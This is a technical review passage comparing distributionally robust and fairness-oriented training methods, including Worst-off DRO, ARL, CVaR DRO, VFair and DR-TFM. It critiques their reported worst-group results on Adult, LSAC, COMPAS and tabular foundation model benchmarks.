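The comparison with the oracle comes from *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, which uses a version of Adult resampled to exaggerate the link between race and income. In this version, 6 percent of Black people and 94 percent of everyone else have high incomes. The four groups are combinations of race and sex, and the score is accuracy on the smallest group. The training set has 12,943 records, about 10 percent of them with group labels.

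The table gives percentages with standard deviations over three runs. The shares come from accuracies that the paper rounds to whole points, and their standard errors are approximate.

| Method | Group labels in training | Smallest group | Average | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 68 ± 1.1 | 92 | 0% |
| DRO without group labels | None | 68 ± 1.7 | 92 | 0% ± 8 |
| Group DRO on the labeled records only | 10% | 67 ± 0.3 | 90 | −7% ± 5 |
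| Worst-off DRO | 10% | 71 ± 0.2 | 91 | 21% ± 4 |
| Group DRO | All | 82 ± 0.9 | 88 | 100% |

DRO without group labels minimizes the losses above a threshold, much like CVaR DRO. It closed none of the gap, even though the researchers used group labels in validation. For every method, they took the five hyperparameter settings with the highest overall accuracy and chose the one that did best on the smallest group.

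The gap comes partly from the resampling. A classifier given a person's race could predict a low income for Black people and a high income for everyone else, and be right 94 percent of the time for both groups. ERM's 68 percent therefore suggests that the network did not receive race as an input. The paper lists race among its features, but the list also includes income, the outcome to predict, so it may just be a list of the dataset's columns.

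### Partial group labels

Worst-off DRO, the method that the paper introduces, uses the known group labels and assumes the worst about the missing ones. If ĝ_ig is the fraction of record i assigned to group g, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_q \; \max_{\hat g \in \mathcal{C}} \; \sum_g q_g \, \frac{\sum_i \hat g_{ig}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i \hat g_{ig}}$$

The weights q are the group weights of ordinary group DRO. The set C contains the assignments that agree with all known labels and give each group close to its expected share of the data.

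For example, three unlabeled records might be divided between two groups that should hold 60 and 40 percent of the data, or 1.8 and 1.2 records. If the first group currently matters more to the objective, it receives all of the record with the highest loss. The record with the middle loss is split 80 to 20 between the first and second groups, and the record with the lowest loss goes entirely to the second group.

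The Worst-off DRO objective lies between group DRO and CVaR DRO. If every record has a group label, it is the same as group DRO. If no record has one and the group shares are fixed, the worst-case assignment puts the highest-loss records in the smallest group and gives that group all the weight. The objective is then the average loss of those records, which is CVaR DRO with α equal to the smallest group's share. With 10 percent of the labels, Worst-off DRO can still fill a small group with high-loss records that don't belong to it, which may explain why it closed only a fifth of the gap.

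If C contains the true assignment, the objective is an upper bound on the group DRO loss, so lowering it protects the true groups. The paper proves that C is likely to contain the true assignment when labels are missing completely at random, meaning that whether a record has a group label is unrelated to anything about the person. But the guarantee is weak for small groups. With K labeled records, the probability that a group's estimated share is off by more than δ is at most 2exp(−2Kδ²). With 1,308 labeled records, this bound exceeds 1 for an error of 1 percentage point, so it is uninformative. The bound falls to 0.3 percent for an error of 5 points, but the smallest group makes up only 4.8 percent of the labeled records, so an error of that size could double its share or reduce it to zero.

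In the paper's image experiments, Worst-off DRO gained 5 of the 23 points between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds and 4 of 35 on CelebA, but 26 of 37 on a version of Colored MNIST. Adding more group labels eventually stopped helping Worst-off DRO, while group DRO on the labeled examples kept improving until it matched the oracle.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

ARL trains a classifier alongside an adversary, which uses each example's features and class to assign weights that maximize the classifier's weighted loss. The adversary is linear, so it can emphasize broad regions of the data where the classifier does badly but can't easily single out individual outliers.

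Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with ERM and two versions of DRO without group labels. They tuned ARL, ERM and one version of DRO for overall AUC, so those results use no group labels in training or tuning. They tuned the other version of DRO by the procedure in the original DRO paper. They also tested weighting by group, which gives each person a weight inversely proportional to the size of their group, or of their combination of group and class. The table shows the worst group's AUC in percent, averaged over ten runs.

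| Method | Group labels in training | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 86.7 | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| DRO, original tuning | No | 84.3 | 63.8 | 57.2 |
| DRO, tuned for AUC | No | 86.9 | 68.3 | 61.6 |
| ARL | No | 88.1 | 79.8 | 65.8 |
| Weighting by group | Yes | 87.6 | 77.2 | 67.9 |
| Weighting by group and class | Yes | 87.7 | 78.4 | 67.8 |
| ARL, adversary sees only group and class | Yes | 88.2 | 80.1 | 68.1 |

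DRO fell below ERM in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 15 points on LSAC. ARL gained 1.4 points over ERM on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC but lost 1.6 on COMPAS. It beat both kinds of group-aware weighting on Adult and LSAC, but the LSAC result means little because both weightings were worse than ERM there.

The study did not include group DRO. The closest substitute is the method in the last row of the table, since its adversary can search for the worst group directly. It beat ERM by only 0.7 to 1.5 points, which is too small a gap for the share closed to be meaningful. ARL recovered most of this gain on Adult and LSAC without group labels.

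The group with the lowest AUC was not always a minority group. On Adult, White men had the lowest average AUC under ARL, at 88.1 percent, barely above their 87.9 percent under ERM. The clearest improvement was for Black women, the smallest group, whose AUC rose from 87.5 to 94.2 percent. Their AUC under ERM varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The published worst-group AUC for ERM, 86.7 percent, is below every group's average, so Lahoti and colleagues apparently took the lowest group in each run before averaging. If so, much of ARL's gain in worst-group AUC comes from avoiding the runs in which ERM did badly on Black women.

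### Why DRO did so badly

DRO may perform poorly because some outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose that 70 percent of people with identical records pass the bar exam. ERM predicts a 70 percent chance of passing for each of them, so the loss is −log 0.7 = 0.36 for those who pass and −log 0.3 = 1.20 for those who fail.

CVaR DRO with α = 0.3 averages only the worst 30 percent of the losses, here 1.20. Lowering the predicted chance to 50 percent makes every loss 0.69, and lowering it further would raise the losses of those who pass, so 50 percent is the best prediction under this objective. The same holds for other sets of identical records where 60 or 40 percent pass, as long as α is no larger than the share with the rarer outcome. If this objective applied within each set, the model would predict 50 percent for everyone and lose all information about who is more likely to pass.

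In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on LSAC and COMPAS with a squared-error loss. DRO's error was close to 0.25 in every group, which is what a constant prediction of 50 percent gives. DRO had made the errors nearly equal across groups by making useless predictions for all of them.

Lahoti and colleagues flipped the class labels of randomly chosen people in Adult and measured AUC for women. ARL and DRO performed about equally until 20 percent of the labels were wrong, and then DRO's AUC dropped sharply. They had set α to 0.2, so beyond that point mislabeled people alone could fill the worst fraction of the data. They suspect that noisy labels also explain the poor results on COMPAS, where an arrest is an imperfect record of whether someone committed another crime.

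### Whether ARL's gains held

Wang and colleagues reran ERM, DRO and ARL with ten runs per dataset and groups based on race and sex. They also tested their own method, VFair, which reduces the variance of the losses while trying to keep the average loss low. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations. It omits DRO on COMPAS because the paper's entry repeats the squared errors from another experiment and is probably a misprint.

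| Method | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.2 ± 0.8 | 74.5 ± 1.8 | 63.2 ± 1.6 |
| DRO | 69.8 ± 0.4 | 52.3 ± 5.1 | – |
| ARL | 80.1 ± 0.9 | 74.8 ± 2.1 | 63.3 ± 2.0 |
| VFair | 80.4 ± 0.5 | 75.3 ± 1.5 | 63.9 ± 0.6 |

ARL was within 0.3 points of ERM on all three datasets. The standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points on Adult and 0.8 to 0.9 on LSAC and COMPAS, so a gain of 2 points is unlikely on Adult but harder to rule out on the other two. Wang and colleagues also scored the models on Adult by F1, which gives more weight to the rarer class, and ARL showed no gain there either, with a worst-group F1 of 71.9 percent compared with 72.2 for ERM.

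Wang and colleagues' model selection may have hidden some differences. For each method, they kept the model from the training pass whose average loss was closest to that of a fully trained ERM model. This suited their goal of improving fairness without reducing overall performance, but it favored models that resembled ERM. VFair's gains in worst-group accuracy were not statistically significant either, but it reduced the worst group's squared error by about 0.007 on both LSAC and COMPAS. Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy does not reflect such improvements because it changes only when a prediction crosses the cutoff.

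Kenfack and colleagues ran ARL, DRO and CVaR DRO with their developers' recommended settings, using logistic regression and seven runs. They measured overall accuracy and several differences between groups, including the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in the share of positive examples that the model identifies. Each cell gives overall accuracy in percent before the slash and this gap in points after it.

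| Method | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.1 / 8.8 | 79.3 / 0.5 | 68.1 / 32.5 |
| ARL | 85.0 / 2.8 | 80.7 / 0.9 | 67.2 / 31.0 |
| DRO | 82.3 / 9.2 | 58.0 / 2.1 | 67.2 / 29.6 |
| CVaR DRO | 82.0 / 16.0 | 77.6 / 1.9 | 66.8 / 30.0 |

The small gap for ARL on Adult, 2.8 points, is unreliable. The paper reports a standard deviation of 9.0 points over seven runs, which is impossible. The gap can't be negative, and seven non-negative numbers with a mean of 2.8 can have a standard deviation of at most about 7.4. With a small neural network instead of logistic regression, the gap was 8.7 points for ARL and 10.0 for ERM, a difference well within the variation between runs.

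DRO did badly on LSAC again, although its accuracy had a standard deviation of 22 points, so some runs must have gone far worse than others. On COMPAS, all three methods reduced the gap slightly and lost about a point of accuracy.

Neither study reproduced ARL's gains, but they don't directly contradict the 2020 results because they didn't measure AUC by group. Kenfack and colleagues also didn't report accuracy for the worst group. A smaller gap between groups doesn't imply better results for the worst group, since a model can also narrow the gap by doing worse on the others.

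### The missing class-balanced baseline

None of these four studies includes in its main comparisons a method that balances only the classes. This omission matters because ARL's weights on Adult look much like class weights. Only 23 percent of the people in that dataset have high incomes, and Lahoti and colleagues found that ARL gave all of them high weights, even those the classifier already got right. Among people with low incomes, ARL gave extra weight only to those the classifier got wrong.

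ARL's weights clustered near 1 and near 4. Class balancing would weight a person with a high income 77/23 = 3.3 times as much as one with a low income, which is not far from ARL's ratio of about 4. When Lahoti and colleagues varied the share of women with high incomes, ARL's weights shifted toward whichever class was rarer. They describe this as a side effect, but without a class-balanced baseline, we can't tell how much of ARL's gain came from upweighting the rarer class. The same question applies to JTT on CivilComments, where its error set was nearly the whole toxic class.

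Adding class labels helped somewhat even when the method already had group labels. The worst group's AUC was 0.2 to 0.7 points higher when ARL's adversary received both group and class than when it received only the group. With fixed weights, adding the class raised AUC by 1.2 points on LSAC but changed it by only 0.1 points on the other two datasets.

Class balancing might do much more on the modified Adult data in the oracle comparison, because race and income are so closely linked in it. If Black people make up 10 percent of the records, low earners make up 14.8 percent, and 64 percent of those low earners are Black. Giving both classes equal weight would raise the total weight on Black people from 10 to about 32 percent. This arithmetic doesn't show how accuracy would change, but it makes class balancing a natural alternative to Worst-off DRO that needs no group labels for training.

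Kenfack and colleagues tested a related method, KSMOTE, which clusters the data into guessed groups and adds examples to the small ones. It did worse than ERM on Adult, with an accuracy of 81.4 percent and an equal opportunity gap of 16.0 points. On LSAC, its accuracy fell to 65.5 percent. These results are weak evidence about class balancing, because KSMOTE depends on how well it guesses the groups.

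### Tabular foundation models

Newer work starts from a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many other tables. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) mainly uses one called TabPFN. To classify a new record, TabPFN compares it with the labeled training records and gives each one an attention weight. The weights add up to one, and the predicted probability of a class is the total weight on the training records from that class.

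Kim and colleagues tested TabPFN on simulated data with two large and two small groups. They varied the large groups' combined share of the training data and kept all four groups equally common in the test data. When the large groups made up 90 percent of the training data, average accuracy over the groups was about 66 percent, but worst-group accuracy was about 31 percent. If accuracy was about equally low on the two small groups, it must have been close to 100 percent on the large ones.

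The attention weights help explain the errors. For a typical test record from a large group, 97 percent of the attention went to training records from the same group. For a record from a small group, 23 percent did. That is far more than the small group's 5 percent share of the training data, but records from other groups still had most of the influence on the prediction.

The proposed method, DR-TFM, adjusts these weights without using true group labels. It first clusters the training records within each class, using the representations that the foundation model has already learned, and treats each cluster as a guessed group. It then applies group DRO to the guessed groups, much as GEORGE did for images. But it trains only a small network that rescales the new record's representation u before the comparison:

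$$\text{attention to record } i \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(k_i^\top (u \odot s(u))\big)$$

Here k_i is the list of numbers that represents training record i, s(u) is the list of scaling factors that the small network produces, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists element by element. If one feature makes records from different groups look alike, a smaller factor reduces that feature's influence. The small network has 8,320 parameters, about 0.016 percent of the whole model.

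After this training, a typical record from a small group gave 56 percent of its attention to its own group, while the share for large groups fell from 97 to 64 percent. Worst-group accuracy improved without any change to the representations, which agrees with the evidence from last-layer retraining that a network's features can be better than its predictions.

The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of a spurious correlation's strength, because increasing the large groups' share also shrinks the small groups. The same is true of most of the experiments with colored digits.

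Kim and colleagues also report that DR-TFM had substantially higher average worst-group accuracy than TabPFN and other robust methods without group labels on five tabular benchmarks. It improved results on ACS Income, a newer census dataset, and with four other foundation models. Neither training nor model selection used true group labels. These comparisons show an advantage over other methods that lack group labels, but they don't measure how much of the gap to group DRO with true labels the method closes.
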